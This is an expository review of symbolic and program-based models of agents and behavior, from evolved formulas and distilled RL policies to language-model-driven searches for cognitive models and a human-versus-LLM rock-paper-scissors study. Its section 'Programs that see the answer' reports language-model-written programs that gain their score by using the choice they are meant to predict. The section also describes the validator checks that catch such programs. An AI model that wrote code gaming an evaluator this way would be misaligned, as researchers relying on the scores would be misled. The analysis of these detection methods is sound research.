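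Short formulas were less helpful for understanding the two-legged walker. In one of its controllers, the command for the first knee is the knee's rotation speed divided by one of the robot's distance readings. The arithmetic is simple, but Videau could not tell from the four formulas how the robot would walk. Short formulas help a reader when the goal depends on the inputs in a simple way, such as reaching a certain position at low speed, but walking forward depends on how several joints work together over time.

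Leonardo Custode and Giovanni Iacca evolve decision trees instead of formulas. A decision tree asks a series of questions about the state, such as whether the cart is moving faster than 1 m/s, and each path through the questions ends at a leaf that gives an action. In their method, evolution supplies only the questions. The actions come from Q-learning, in which each leaf keeps an estimate of the future reward for every action and updates it from experience. Genetti et al. (2025), in *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning for Interpretable Decision-Making in Supply Chain Management*, who apply this kind of two-level search to supply chains, describe how it works. If the agent takes action a at leaf L, receives reward r and next arrives at leaf L′, the estimate Q(L, a) moves part of the way toward

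r + γ·max Q(L′, a′)

where the maximum is over the possible next actions a′, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts later rewards. Evolution then scores the tree by how well the agent did. Without the inner step, a tree with useful questions would fail whenever its leaves had the wrong actions, and the search would discard it.

According to *SMOSE* (2024), trees produced this way perform about as well as leading black-box methods on several simple benchmarks. *BASIL* (2025) evolves compact sets of rules, also for reward and by interacting with the environment, and deliberately keeps a varied collection of them. All of this work is useful because it makes a trained network unnecessary rather than explaining one, which is what Rudin recommends for high-stakes decisions.

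### Programs that imitate trained agents

Most of the more successful imitation work does not use evolution. *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Murali and colleagues, 2018) trained a network to drive a simulated racing car, then searched for a program that behaved similarly by making local changes to candidates. The programs could drive more smoothly than the networks and transferred more easily to environments not used in training. If a program is meant to imitate the network, however, these improvements count as errors because they are departures from the network's behavior.

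*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) fits decision trees to trained agents and turns them into programs that people can edit. The trees can test combinations of features, such as the difference between two positions, and the programs performed as well as the agents. Kohler and colleagues used conventional fitting methods to distill trained networks into about 40,000 policies, including linear formulas, decision trees and small networks. To compare how readable these were without asking people, they rewrote each policy as a program of simple steps and measured its size and running time. No single type of policy gave the best balance of readability and reward across all tasks, and a more readable policy sometimes earned more reward than a less readable one.

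Measures of a surrogate's fidelity to a policy should include how often the two agree in states that the surrogate reaches on its own, and in states that neither controller normally reaches. Reward and program size do not measure fidelity.

Eberhardinger and colleagues used genetic programming to imitate short stretches of an agent's behavior rather than its whole policy. The agent had learned to find its way out of a maze while seeing only a five-by-five patch of cells at a time. It could turn left, turn right or move forward. The candidate programs could check what was in particular cells and choose an action accordingly. A program got credit for a stretch only if it reproduced every action in it, which is difficult for long stretches. A program that independently matched each action with 99 percent probability would reproduce a ten-step stretch 90 percent of the time but an 80-step stretch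 only 45 percent.

The search started with stretches of three steps and gradually lengthened them, keeping the population from one length to the next. It also turned useful fragments of successful programs into new building blocks. With two of these fragments, the rule "if there is a wall ahead, turn left, otherwise move forward" needed only three elements. To limit bloat, the fitness function penalized each element by 0.025, so 40 extra elements carried the same penalty as one missed stretch.

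Genetic programming took 14 minutes to work through stretches of three to nine steps, compared with 208 minutes for a systematic search and more than eight hours for CodeT5, a small language model from 2021. It was less accurate than the systematic search on stretches of up to about 35 steps, but it could imitate stretches twice as long as DreamCoder, an established program-writing system, could.

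Eberhardinger and colleagues warn that programs for short stretches can give false explanations, because they may check cells that did not affect the agent's decision. A program that always moves forward reproduces every walk down a straight corridor, so it could also falsely suggest that the agent ignores the walls. Longer stretches with more turns rule out more of these programs, so the researchers care more about length than about accuracy on short stretches. They have not yet extracted a program for the agent's complete policy.

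### Learned learning rules

Training a network requires an *optimizer*, a rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. The simplest one subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from the weights. Researchers also train networks to act as optimizers. Such a *learned optimizer* resembles an agent because each change it makes to the weights affects the next gradient it receives.

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (*Symbolic Learning to Optimize*, 2022) used genetic programming to imitate learned optimizers. At each step, they recorded the 20 most recent gradients and the network's output, then searched for a formula relating the two. They first tested the method on hand-written optimizers whose formulas they knew. It recovered the simplest one exactly in 49 seconds. For momentum, which gives each past gradient 0.6 times the weight of the one after it, the correct weights are 1, 0.6, 0.36,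 0.22, 0.13 and so on. The search returned 1, 0.6, 0.35, 0.22 and 0.12, plus a small term for older gradients.

The search recovered some of the known equations only approximately, although Zheng and colleagues say it reproduced them faithfully. Its formula for Adam, a widely used optimizer, contained unnecessary terms and had an R² of 0.89. In an artificial rule containing e^g, where g is an earlier gradient, the search replaced e^g with 1 + g, which is close only when g is small. That formula still had an R² of 0.98, so a high R² did not guarantee that a formula had the right form.

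The search extracted a formula from one learned optimizer. The formula has a step size that shrinks over time, a weighted sum of past gradients, and functions that limit large values. Engineers build all three into optimizers by hand, so the result is plausible. But the formula also contains the step number, which the network never received as an input. If the network does take smaller steps as training goes on, it must either track time in its internal memory or respond to some change in the gradients. Clearing the memory halfway through training would be one way to test which.

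Zheng and colleagues also used the formulas as optimizers, which tests whether errors build up. The task was to train a small image classifier somewhat deeper than the one used to train the learned optimizers. Replacing one learned optimizer, which received only raw gradients, with a formula raised the final loss from 0.19 to 0.33. For four others, the loss rose by only 0.01 or 0.02. Those four received averaged and rescaled gradients as inputs, so they had to store less information from earlier steps. Lemos and colleagues similarly helped their search by supplying distances.

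In the best-known result from this work, Zheng and colleagues took a formula that matched its learned optimizer with an R² of 0.88, readjusted its constants on a large image classifier, and used it to train such classifiers. One reached an accuracy of 95.40 percent, compared with 95.31 percent for the best setting of ordinary gradient descent. Because they readjusted the constants to improve the formula's own results rather than its imitation of the learned optimizer, this success is not evidence that the original formula described the optimizer well.

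Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, compared several ways of producing learning rules for agents, including symbolic distillation with PySR, which is again imitation. They generated artificial inputs and computed a learned rule's outputs on them. This covers a wider variety of situations than recording the rule during training, and needs no further simulation. They consistently got better agents by taking the most accurate formula on PySR's list than by letting PySR balance accuracy against complexity. This makes sense if the aim is a good learning rule, but it sacrifices some of the readability expected of a formula.

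They did not try evolving formulas directly for reward because it would take too much computation. An earlier search for an ordinary optimizer had needed 30,000 candidates in a single run, and testing each candidate on agents would mean training an agent in simulation. Searches that used language models worked with tens of candidates, provided that they started from a good existing algorithm.

### Images, memory and several actions at once

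Goldie and colleagues conclude that formulas scale poorly to learned rules that have many inputs or memory. One of their rules needs only two quantities, which it receives in seven combinations. Another, an optimizer, receives 12 quantities, including six running averages of the gradient. In a version with memory, the network also passes a set of numbers to itself at each step. A formula that imitates this network must reproduce those numbers accurately as well, because any errors in them feed back into its own inputs, even when the environment tolerates mistakes.

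Evolving a policy for reward makes memory less of a problem, since the search can leave out inputs the task doesn't require. In Hein and colleagues' experiments, policies could use 180 past readings from the plant, but the formulas for one of its controls mainly used the current load and that control's own setting two to four steps earlier. A network given the same 180 readings may respond slightly to all of them, and a formula evolved to imitate it would have to reproduce those responses or have the differences counted as error.

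Policies that act on images are harder to turn into readable rules, because a single pixel means very little. The successful programs above worked with named quantities such as positions, speeds and the contents of cells. In *Interpretable pipelines with evolutionarily optimized modules for reinforcement learning tasks*, Custode and Iacca (2022) evolved policies for Atari video games that first extract a few features from the screen and then choose an action. These policies earned about as much reward as black-box methods under standard conditions, but did worse when the game skipped a random number of frames between decisions. Their rules are hard to read if the extracted features are hard to interpret, which is also true of formulas built on a transformer's internal numbers.

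Agents that take several actions at once pose a different problem, because an expression tree has only one output. Videau therefore evolved a separate tree for each joint, and Hein and colleagues fitted a separate imitation for each of the plant's three controls. But legs have to move in step, and a formula for one joint may work only with particular formulas for the others. Linear genetic programming could help, because one list of instructions can calculate a value once and use it for every joint. In Videau's experiments, however, the evolved programs did not share values in this way and performed no better overall than the trees. In *MAPLE*, Vacher (2025) developed a form of linear genetic programming for agents with several continuous actions.

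## Evolving behavioral programs with a language model

A researcher studying a person or an animal usually has only a fixed record of past choices. The choices are noisy, and they depend on what the subject remembers, which the record doesn't contain. A symbolic hypothesis about the subject therefore has to be a program that keeps a memory and gives probabilities instead of definite actions. Genetic programming can evolve such programs, but a random edit to ordinary code usually breaks it, so in recent searches a language model writes the edits.

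Suppose a rat chooses again and again between two ports, each of which sometimes gives a reward. A standard hypothesis is that the rat keeps a value for each port and, after each visit, moves that port's value part of the way toward the reward it got (1 or 0):

```
value[choice] = value[choice] + rate * (reward - value[choice])
```

The probability that the rat returns to the port it has just visited is then

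P(return) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β·(value[choice] − value[other])))

where β sets how strongly the values control the choice. If both values start at 0.5, the rate is 0.3 and β is 3, one reward raises the chosen port's value to 0.65, and the rat returns with a probability of 0.61. A language model asked to improve this program might add a line that makes the rat gradually forget the port it didn't visit:

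```
value[other] = value[other] * (1 - forget)
```

If `forget` is 0.2, the other port's value drops to 0.4 and the probability of returning rises to 0.68. If real rats return that often, the new program predicts them better. Random edits could also produce this line, but only piece by piece, and most of the intermediate programs would be no better than the original.

### The search loop

Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues introduced FunSearch in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2024). FunSearch pairs a language model with an evolutionary algorithm and an automatic evaluator. They used it on mathematical problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check, so the evaluator could catch the model's mistakes. AlphaEvolve, a later system from Google DeepMind, uses the same approach. Castro, Tomasev and colleagues adapted FunSearch to choice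 data in *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior* (2025) and called the result CogFunSearch.

The search starts from a template. This is a short program that receives the last choice, the last reward and a list of numbers that serves as its memory, and returns an updated memory and a probability for each possible next choice. In each round, the system draws a few programs from the population, favoring those with high scores, and puts them into a prompt along with their scores and a description of the experiment. The language model then writes changes to one of them. An inner loop fits the new program's parameters, such as `rate` and `forget`, to the recorded choices by gradient descent. The program's score is its normalized likelihood on choices that the inner loop did not use:

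normalized likelihood = exp((1/T)·Σ ln pₜ)

where pₜ is the probability that the program gave to the choice the subject actually made on trial t, and T is the number of trials. If a program gave probabilities of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8 to three choices, its score is 0.62. Guessing between two ports scores 0.5.

*AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* (Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues, 2026) describes the data splits it reuses from CogFunSearch. The search uses data from only half of the subjects. For each one, the inner loop fits the parameters to the even-numbered sessions and scores the program on the odd-numbered ones, then does the reverse. The final test repeats this procedure on the other subjects, with newly fitted parameters. A program that scores well on this test works for subjects whose data the search never used, and its parameters carry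 over from one session to another. Each fruit fly took part in only one session, so the researchers fitted one set of parameters to many flies together.

### What the language model already knows

A language model has been trained on a great deal of psychology, so it needs far fewer attempts than a search by random edits. Lemos and colleagues' search tested more than 100 million equations to recover Newton's law. *Generating Computational Cognitive Models using Large Language Models* (Rmus, Jagadish and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called GeCCo that tries 30 programs in a run. An open-source model proposes three programs in each of ten rounds, and before each new round it is given the best program so far and the names of the parameters it has already used. GeCCo is evolutionary only in a loose sense, because it keeps a single parent rather than a population.

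The prompt affects the results, though by how much depends on the system. An early version of CogFunSearch found better programs when the prompt described the data and suggested reinforcement learning as a framework. Rmus and colleagues removed parts of GeCCo's prompt and measured the effect on BIC, the Bayesian information criterion:

BIC = k·ln n − 2·ln L

where k is the number of parameters, n the number of choices and L the probability the program gives to all of them together. Lower is better. By their estimates, feedback from earlier rounds improved BIC by about 17 points, sample data by 13, the task description by 10 and the template by 9. Kwon, Seo and Lee (2026), in *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models*, ran a similar test on their own system, DisCo, and found almost no effect. But the model still received a working reinforcement-learning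 program and a list of clearly named inputs, which may have told it most of what it needed.

The same knowledge biases the search toward textbook theories. Some prompts encourage this directly, and one of the instructions that Kasenberg and colleagues' system picks at random is a request for an idea "commonly used in the literature". When Kwon and colleagues started DisCo from a program that only guessed, it produced close variants of the standard models for learning and memory. Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, found Q-learning, another textbook method, in nearly all of the best programs for two very different kinds of player. They take this as a sign that the idea isn't a quirk of the few programs they analyze. That is reasonable, but one language model wrote all the programs, so their similarity is weaker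 evidence about the players than agreement between independent researchers would be.

Familiar names can also mislead. One program that Wang and colleagues print has a parameter called `regret_learning_rate`, but it controls a step that shifts the values of unchosen moves toward a neutral level, which most psychologists would call forgetting.

Rmus and colleagues found no sign that the language model had memorized their prompts, but its training data could still have included papers that analyzed the same experiments.

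### Fit against expert models and neural networks

Castro and colleagues report that their programs outperformed the best existing cognitive models of choices by people, rats and fruit flies. An earlier version of the work, *Automated Discovery of Interpretable Cognitive Programs underlying Reward-guided behavior* (Castro Rivadeneira, Stachenfeld and colleagues, 2025), covered only rats. It reached the same result for them, but also found that a simple neural network predicted their choices significantly better than either the expert model or the evolved programs, so the programs had missed some regularity in the choices.

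The abstract of the final paper mentions only that the programs outperformed cognitive models, and two later papers by overlapping teams disagree about how they compare with neural networks. Wang and colleagues write that language models had already produced programs that fit as well as neural networks, citing CogFunSearch as an example. Kasenberg and colleagues write that CogFunSearch and similar searches had fallen short of neural networks. The rat result supports Kasenberg and colleagues' account.

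Kasenberg and colleagues tried to close the gap with DataDIVER, which runs AlphaEvolve in two stages. The first ignores length and looks only for the best fit, for up to 100,000 steps. They compared its best programs with expert models and with recurrent neural networks, which carry a memory from one trial to the next. This table gives the programs' average advantage on subjects that the search had not seen, in percentage points of normalized likelihood:

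| Dataset | Over the expert model | Over the network |
|---|---|---|
| People, four options | 5.8 | −0.9 |
| Rats, two ports | 0.5 | no significant difference |
| Flies, two odors | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Monkeys, three images | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Rats, two-step task | 1.4 | 0.2 |

The programs largely match the networks in predictive accuracy. The monkey result is weak evidence of this, since the network did worse than the expert model, probably because it had too little data. On the human data, where the programs improved most on the expert model, the network still predicted better than the programs did.

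The best-fitting programs were also far too complicated to serve as explanations. One of them stores 20 quantities in memory and contains several overlapping versions of the same learning rule.

### Measuring and reducing the length of code

To compare programs by length, both DataDIVER and the rock-paper-scissors study use *Halstead effort*, an estimate of the work it takes to write or understand a piece of code. It counts operators (such as + and =) and operands (variables and constants):

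volume = (N₁ + N₂)·log₂(η₁ + η₂)
difficulty = (η₁/2)·(N₂/η₂)
effort = volume·difficulty

N₁ and N₂ are the total numbers of operators and operands, and η₁ and η₂ are the numbers of different operators and operands. For example, the learning rule for the rat can be written more simply as `value = value + rate * (reward - value)`. If brackets are not counted, this rule has four operators, all different, and five operands, of which three are different. Its volume is about 25, its difficulty is 3.3 and its effort is 84. Adding the line `other = other * (1 - forget)` raises the effort to 159.

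Halstead effort doesn't capture everything that makes a program hard to read. Renaming `rate` to `q7` would make the program harder to read without changing its effort. A call to a library function counts as a single operator however much the function does, so a search that minimizes effort may select one dense line over several plain ones. The human program in the rock-paper-scissors study has lines like this, which multiply four arrays in one call.

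DataDIVER's second stage tells the language model to simplify the programs and rejects any whose fit falls below a set floor. Kasenberg and colleagues set the floors at 50, 75 and 90 percent of the way from the expert model's score to the best program's score. If those scores were 0.60 and 0.64, the lowest floor would be 0.62. They leave simplification to a separate stage so that early pressure for brevity won't keep the search from finding complicated programs that fit well. The best-fitting programs had on average nearly 13 times the Halstead effort of the expert models. Programs at the lowest floor had about 60 percent of the expert models' effort, and nearly all the programs still predicted better than the expert models did. Another language model then rewrote each program for readability, and an automatic test on random inputs checked that the program's outputs had not changed.

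The shorter programs made it possible to see what the search had found. In the human task, people choose repeatedly among four keys, each of which gives between 1 and 100 points. Kasenberg and colleagues deleted or replaced each operation in the programs in turn and measured the loss of fit. They found that the latest reward could simply replace a key's old value, although the programs had at first seemed to contain the usual, more complex rule, which moves the value gradually toward each reward. The values of the other three keys drift toward the average of recent rewards.

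This leads to the odd prediction that a high reward on the last trial should make a person stay with the same key, but high rewards before that should make the person more likely to switch. The last reward erases the effect of earlier rewards on the chosen key's value, but those earlier rewards still raise the values of the other keys. Under the usual gradual rule, earlier rewards would encourage staying. Kasenberg and colleagues found the predicted pattern in the data.

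They confirmed another prediction about habits. In two of the programs, pressing a different key once erases the tendency to repeat the previous key. The chance that a person returned to a key after one switch rose with the number of times in a row they had pressed it, but only up to about five presses, after which it fell. Standard models predict that it keeps rising. Both confirmations come from the dataset used in the search, so they show that the programs picked up real patterns in that dataset. Kasenberg and colleagues acknowledge that new experiments would be a stronger test of whether people's memory works this way.

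GeCCo measures simplicity differently, using BIC, which counts parameters and ignores the length of the code. This can determine which model scores best. In one of the four tasks, people choose between two options described by four yes-or-no features, each with a stated reliability. The expert model fits a weight for each feature. GeCCo's best program uses the stated reliabilities and a single discount that changes how much the later features count. Its average BIC was 39.4, against 52.0 for the expert model.

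That is GeCCo's largest advantage, but the likelihoods that Rmus and colleagues report imply a BIC penalty of about 4.6 points per parameter. Having three fewer parameters would lower the BIC by nearly 14 points, which is more than the whole difference. The difference was also almost the same for every participant, as expected if it came from a fixed penalty. So GeCCo's program is simpler than the expert model but probably doesn't predict the choices any better. In the other three tasks, GeCCo's programs were ahead by five to eight points, and in the planning task the difference in average BIC was not statistically significant.

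### People and language models at rock-paper-scissors

Wang and colleagues used the same kind of search to compare people with language models. They took existing data from 411 people, who made 129,087 choices in games of rock-paper-scissors against computer opponents. A full game had 300 rounds, and a win was worth 3 points, a tie 0 and a loss −1. They then had four language models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT 5.1 and the open-weight GPT OSS 120B) play under conditions as similar as possible. Each model played 20 games against each of 15 bots, making 90,000 choices in total. The models were queried in November and December 2025, so the results are for models that are now about a year old.

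Seven of the bots follow a fixed rule, such as playing the move that beats their own last move, 90 percent of the time. The other eight use patterns in the player's moves to predict the next one, then play the move that beats it. A player who moves at random wins a third of the rounds on average, and players can do consistently better only by working out the bot's pattern.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT 5.1 won more often than people did and reached a nearly optimal win rate sooner against the fixed-rule bots, though people eventually reached a similar rate. GPT OSS 120B got worse as its games went on. None of the players could exploit the most complex fixed-rule bot.

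To compare the players, Wang and colleagues ran AlphaEvolve separately on each player's data, with Gemini 2.5 Flash writing the programs. The template chose each move with equal probability. Using half of the games, the search maximized likelihood and minimized Halstead effort at the same time. BIC could not have distinguished the programs by simplicity, because they all had the same number of parameters. On the other half of the games, the best programs predicted all five players better than a model from behavioral game theory that Wang and colleagues had extended for the purpose. The programs matched a recurrent network in predicting people and GPT OSS 120B, and beat it on the other three players.

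Many programs of very different lengths fitted almost equally well, so Wang and colleagues chose one by a rule they call "simplest-but-best". From the Pareto front of likelihood and effort, they kept the programs whose likelihood on the second half of the games was within 0.005 of the best, and took the one with the lowest effort.

The margin is small compared with the gain over guessing. The chosen program for Gemini 2.5 Flash scores 0.491, and guessing scores 0.333. But the difference applies to every choice, so over a 300-round game, a program that scored 0.486 instead of 0.491 would give the choices a joint probability about 20 times lower. An ordinary statistical test on this much data would reject the shorter program, so the rule makes sense only if the aim is to see the main structure of the behavior. Wang and colleagues used the second half of the games both to choose the programs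 and to report their scores, which probably makes the scores slightly too high.

They next tested how well each program could describe the other players. They refitted every program's parameters to each of the five datasets before scoring it, so a low score suggests that the program has the wrong structure rather than the wrong constants. The programs for the two Gemini models and GPT 5.1 were nearly interchangeable. Their gap to the best-fitting program was 0 on Gemini 2.5 Pro's games, 0.005 on Gemini 2.5 Flash's and 0.017 on GPT 5.1's. The human program predicted every language model significantly worse than that model's own program did, and the language models' programs did significantly worse on people. GPT OSS 120B's program described the other players poorly.

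All five programs learn values for the moves and also keep a model of the opponent. They differ in how much the opponent model stores:

| Player | What the opponent model tracks | Numbers stored | Learns from moves not played |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Frequency of each move | 3 | No |
| GPT OSS 120B | Frequency of each move | 3 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro | Frequency of each move after each previous move | 9 | Yes |
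| GPT 5.1 | Frequency of each move after each pair of previous moves | 27 | Yes |

A bot that usually cycles from rock to paper to scissors plays each move about a third of the time, so over a long game the three frequencies don't help predict its next move. The nine-number model soon captures the pattern that paper usually follows rock. Wang and colleagues conclude that the three stronger language models win more because they keep more complex models of their opponents.

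The programs fit this explanation, but they also fit others. People do beat the simple bots, and the human program has a way to do it. It looks up values in a 27-entry table using three frequencies that give more weight to recent moves. If the frequencies mostly reflect the opponent's last move, the program can learn from its rewards that scissors tends to win after the opponent plays rock, without ever predicting paper. The stronger models may also learn faster because their programs work out what the other two moves would have earned, as the last column of the table shows, and so learn more from each round. But GPT OSS 120B's program does this too, and that model played badly. It would help to separate the two explanations if researchers shrank the opponent model in Gemini's program, or removed the learning from unplayed moves, and measured how much worse the program fit.

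Two differences in the data could also make people look less sophisticated. The language models received a written record of the whole game before every move, while people saw the result of each round and had to remember the earlier ones. The second difference is that one set of parameters describes hundreds of people, who may have followed different strategies, while each language model's data come from a single player. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their program describes average behavior and that expert players would probably model their opponents in more detail.

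They also tested the programs by having them choose moves, and the resulting win rates closely matched the real ones. But the programs based each move on the game's real history, so an error could not affect later rounds, unlike when a formula controlled the cart. Kasenberg and colleagues used a harder test, in which their programs generated whole sessions of choices and learned from the resulting rewards. The simulated choices reproduced many patterns in the real data that the expert models' choices did not.

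The main limit, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge, is that the programs' predictions support them only as "candidate explanations" and do not show how people or language models actually decide. For the language models, they suggest looking inside the networks for signs of the opponent models and learned values. Until someone does, the result concerns only the programs' fidelity to behavior, and their faithfulness to the underlying process is unknown.

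### Programs that see the answer

A language model can also write a program that scores well by cheating. The program has to receive the subject's choices in order to learn from them, and a small mistake can let it use a choice before predicting it. Kwon and colleagues print an example from a planning task:

```
Q_net[a1[t]] += optim
probs1[t] = softmax(beta, Q_net)
```

Here `a1[t]` is the choice the person made on trial t. The first line raises the value of that choice, and the second uses the values to "predict" that same choice. The larger the parameter `optim`, the better the prediction. A reader might take the program for a theory about optimism, since the language model's comment on the line calls it an optimism bias.

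To prevent this, a DisCo component called the Validator tests each program before it is fitted. A program must give the same output when it runs twice on the same input, and its prediction must not depend on the choice it is predicting. To catch programs that use data from later trials, the Validator corrupts observations after a randomly chosen trial and checks that the prediction for that trial stays the same. It also bans negative positions in lists. In Python, position −1 means the last item, so a program that looks up "the previous choice" on the first trial would get the final choice of the session.

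A second component, the Cleaner, uses the parameters' fitted values to look for redundant ones. If two parameters have a correlation above 0.9, or a parameter hardly varies across people, it prompts the language model to remove or merge them, and keeps the shorter program if its BIC is about as good. This helps when the aim is to measure differences between people. Removing parameters that hardly vary is riskier when the aim is to describe how people choose, because a process that works the same way in everyone would also produce such a parameter.

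Kwon and colleagues tested DisCo on a planning task with 548 people, a learning task with 386 and a word-memory task with 1,358. Each search produced 200 programs. The inner loop fitted the parameters to the first half of each person's trials, and the score was the BIC on the second half. They ran every search with five random seeds, starting either from a program that only guessed or from a standard model. These are the average scores, with standard deviations, for people whom the search had not seen:

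| Task | Standard model | DisCo, starting from guessing | DisCo, starting from the standard model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 255.2 | 240.5 ± 8.1 | 221.3 ± 2.8 |
| Learning | 76.1 | 70.6 ± 0.2 | 74.5 ± 2.2 |
| Memory | 61.8 | 52.0 ± 0.04 | 56.0 ± 1.9 |

The starting point mattered in every task. Starting from existing theory helped the search a good deal in planning but hindered it in learning and memory. In planning, starting from a simpler standard model that ignores the task's structure worked just as well, with an average of 221.2.

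A better score did not always mean a better theory. In the learning task, the best program evolved from guessing was the standard model with one learning rate instead of two. If BIC counts the 45 choices in the second half, dropping a parameter lowers the penalty by ln 45, which accounts for 3.8 points of the 5.4-point gain.

The memory result is stranger because the two models should make nearly the same predictions once fitted, yet their scores differ by about ten points. The standard model uses two parameters to set the probability of recognizing a studied word and the probability of mistaking a new word for a studied one. DisCo's best program from guessing does the same with a slightly different curve, and either model can produce almost any pair of probabilities. The scores probably differ because DisCo's program limits its parameters more tightly. Many people make no false recognitions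 in the first half of the test. A model without tight limits then gives such an error almost zero probability, and is penalized heavily if one occurs in the second half.

To see what the Validator and the Cleaner contributed, Kwon and colleagues switched each of them off in the planning task:

| Components in use | Starting from the simpler model | Starting from the standard model |
|---|---|---|
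| Both | 221.2 ± 1.8 | 221.3 ± 2.8 |
| Validator only | 218.1 ± 3.2 | 222.3 ± 4.1 |
| Cleaner only | 199.4 ± 38.1 | 195.1 ± 33.3 |
| Neither | 158.4 ± 65.5 | 224.5 ± 3.5 |

The lower averages without the Validator are suspect. One run without either component reached a BIC of 37, while guessing would score about 277 on this task. A BIC of 37 means that the program assigned an average probability of more than 90 percent to the choices people made, which no legitimate model of this task comes close to doing. Without the Validator, between 7 and 18 percent of the programs that the search accepted gave random outputs, and between 1 and 2.5 percent used the choice they were supposed to predict. None used future data, which the prompt forbids.

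Kwon and colleagues credit the Cleaner with making the search stable, but their figures support this only weakly. Scores were stable whenever the Validator was on, with or without the Cleaner, and varied widely with the Cleaner alone. The evidence that the Validator leads to more meaningful parameters is also mixed. In programs that started from the standard model, the parameter for planning ahead was higher in people with higher IQs and lower in older people, as earlier studies suggest. This pattern appeared in all five runs with both components and in all five runs with neither.

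The direct comparison with GeCCo supports the case for checks more clearly. Given the same language model, starting programs and number of attempts, DisCo produced a valid final program in all 15 runs, and GeCCo did so in only nine. Some of GeCCo's invalid programs used the choice they were supposed to predict. Others miscalculated their own likelihood, which can happen because the language model writes that part of the code in GeCCo, whereas DisCo calculates the likelihood separately.

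The test determines which system's valid programs fit better. DisCo's method fits programs to the first half of the trials and scores them on the second half. On this test, DisCo had the better average on every task, and on memory it scored 56 against GeCCo's 838 (lower is better). Kwon and colleagues then fitted and scored the programs on all of each person's trials, as GeCCo does. The two systems tied on planning and learning, but on memory GeCCo scored 77, the standard model 84 and DisCo 90. GeCCo's memory programs shift their threshold for a "yes" answer according to the person's earlier answers, so they can follow a sequence they were fitted to but predict the answers that come next very poorly.

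## Why different programs can fit the same behavior

Wang and colleagues searched for programs that play rock-paper-scissors the way people do. They found many that fit the behavior almost equally well, so they needed a rule to choose one. More data would probably have ruled out some of these programs, but in other cases no amount of data would help. *Non-identifiability* means that the available data are not enough to choose between different hypotheses. It can arise in at least four ways, and a remedy for one may not work for another.

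### Four kinds of tie

Two hypotheses may be the same function written differently. One of the cart networks computed a push of −2x − 3v, which most readers would take as a pull toward the center plus a brake. The same function can also be written as

push = 3·(−(2/3)·x − v)

Both formulas give the same push in every state, although this one looks like a different strategy, that of aiming for a speed toward the center of two-thirds of the distance per second and correcting any difference from the current speed. Asking which formula is correct makes sense only if someone also makes a claim about the steps between the state and the push.

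Redundant parameters cause a different kind of tie. Suppose the program for the rat with two ports multiplies each reward by a parameter called `scale`:

```
value[choice] = value[choice] + rate * (scale * reward - value[choice])
```

If both values start at zero, every value the program stores is proportional to `scale`. The probability of each choice depends only on β times the difference in values, so `scale` and β affect the choices only through their product. With a rate of 0.3, a scale of 1 and a β of 3, one reward raises the port's value to 0.3, and the rat returns with a probability of 0.71. With a scale of 10 and a β of 0.3, the value rises to 3 and the probability is again 0.71. The two settings also give the same probabilities on all later trials.

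Psychologically, though, `scale` is how much the rat likes the reward and β is how consistently it picks the better port. If a drug lowers their product, we can't tell from the rat's choices whether it now cares less about the reward or has become more erratic. The safest approach is to fix one parameter and report the product. DisCo's Cleaner is meant to reduce this kind of redundancy by merging strongly correlated parameters. The two settings can be told apart if both values start at 0.5 whatever the scale, because the settings then give probabilities of 0.61 and 0.70 after one reward. But this relies on an assumption about what the rat expected before it started.

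A tie can also exist only in the data, as it did for the cart whose recorded journeys all had v = −x. Suppose a researcher instead puts a cart in various starting states and records the first push that a network gives in each. By accident, every starting state has v = −0.5x. All of these formulas fit the record perfectly:

| Formula | Push at x = 1, v = −0.5 (recorded) | Push at x = 1, v = 0 (not recorded) |
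|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 1 |
| 2x + 2v | 1 | 2 |
| −2v | 1 | 0 |
| −x − 4v | 1 | −1 |

Each formula equals x + k·(x + 2v) for some k, and x + 2v is zero in every recorded state, so any k fits the data. If the cart starts at rest 1 meter from the center, two of the formulas drive it farther away, one leaves it there, and one brings it back toward the center. A million more rows with v = −0.5x would not help choose between them.

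The hardest hypotheses to tell apart are those that agree on every possible input but describe different processes. For example, a rat might always return to a port that has just given a reward and always switch after one that has not. A "look-back" program for this behavior stores the last port and whether it gave a reward, then computes the next choice when the next trial begins. A "plan-ahead" program computes the choice as soon as the result is available and stores only which port to visit next. The two programs make the same choices for any sequence of rewards, but someone who could read the rat's memory between trials would find a record of the last reward only if the rat used the look-back program. Tan and colleagues' particle networks raised the same problem, since the edge function could output either a force or an acceleration without changing the predictions.

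### Machines and minds that behave alike

In *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines*, Edward Moore (1956) worked out which of these ties an experiment can break. Moore's machines have a finite number of internal states. At each step they receive an input, give an output and move to a new state. The experimenter chooses the inputs and sees the outputs but can't see the internal states.

Moore proved that for any finite experiment on a machine, some other machine would have given the same results but would behave differently in a further experiment. The rat, for instance, might follow its rule until it goes unrewarded ten times in a row, and then do something else. A record without such a run can't rule this out. But if the machine has at most a known number of states and can get from any state to any other, a long enough experiment identifies its behavior completely.

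Even complete knowledge of the behavior does not identify the machine. Moore showed that among machines of this type that behave alike, only one has the fewest states, apart from how the states are named. In the look-back program, the memories "left port, reward" and "right port, no reward" both lead to the left port, and the program then responds to later rewards in the same way. Merging such pairs reduces its four memories to two and turns it into the plan-ahead program. Moore's result gives "the smallest machine" an exact meaning, but it gives no reason to believe that a rat or a trained network uses that machine.

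Many small programs can solve the same task. In *A vast space of compact strategies for effective decisions* (2024), Ma and Hermundstad enumerated programs with up to five internal states for a foraging task with changing conditions and found about a quarter of a million that solved it effectively. Knowing only that an animal does well at the task rules out very few of these programs, but they don't all behave alike, so the animal's choices could rule out many.

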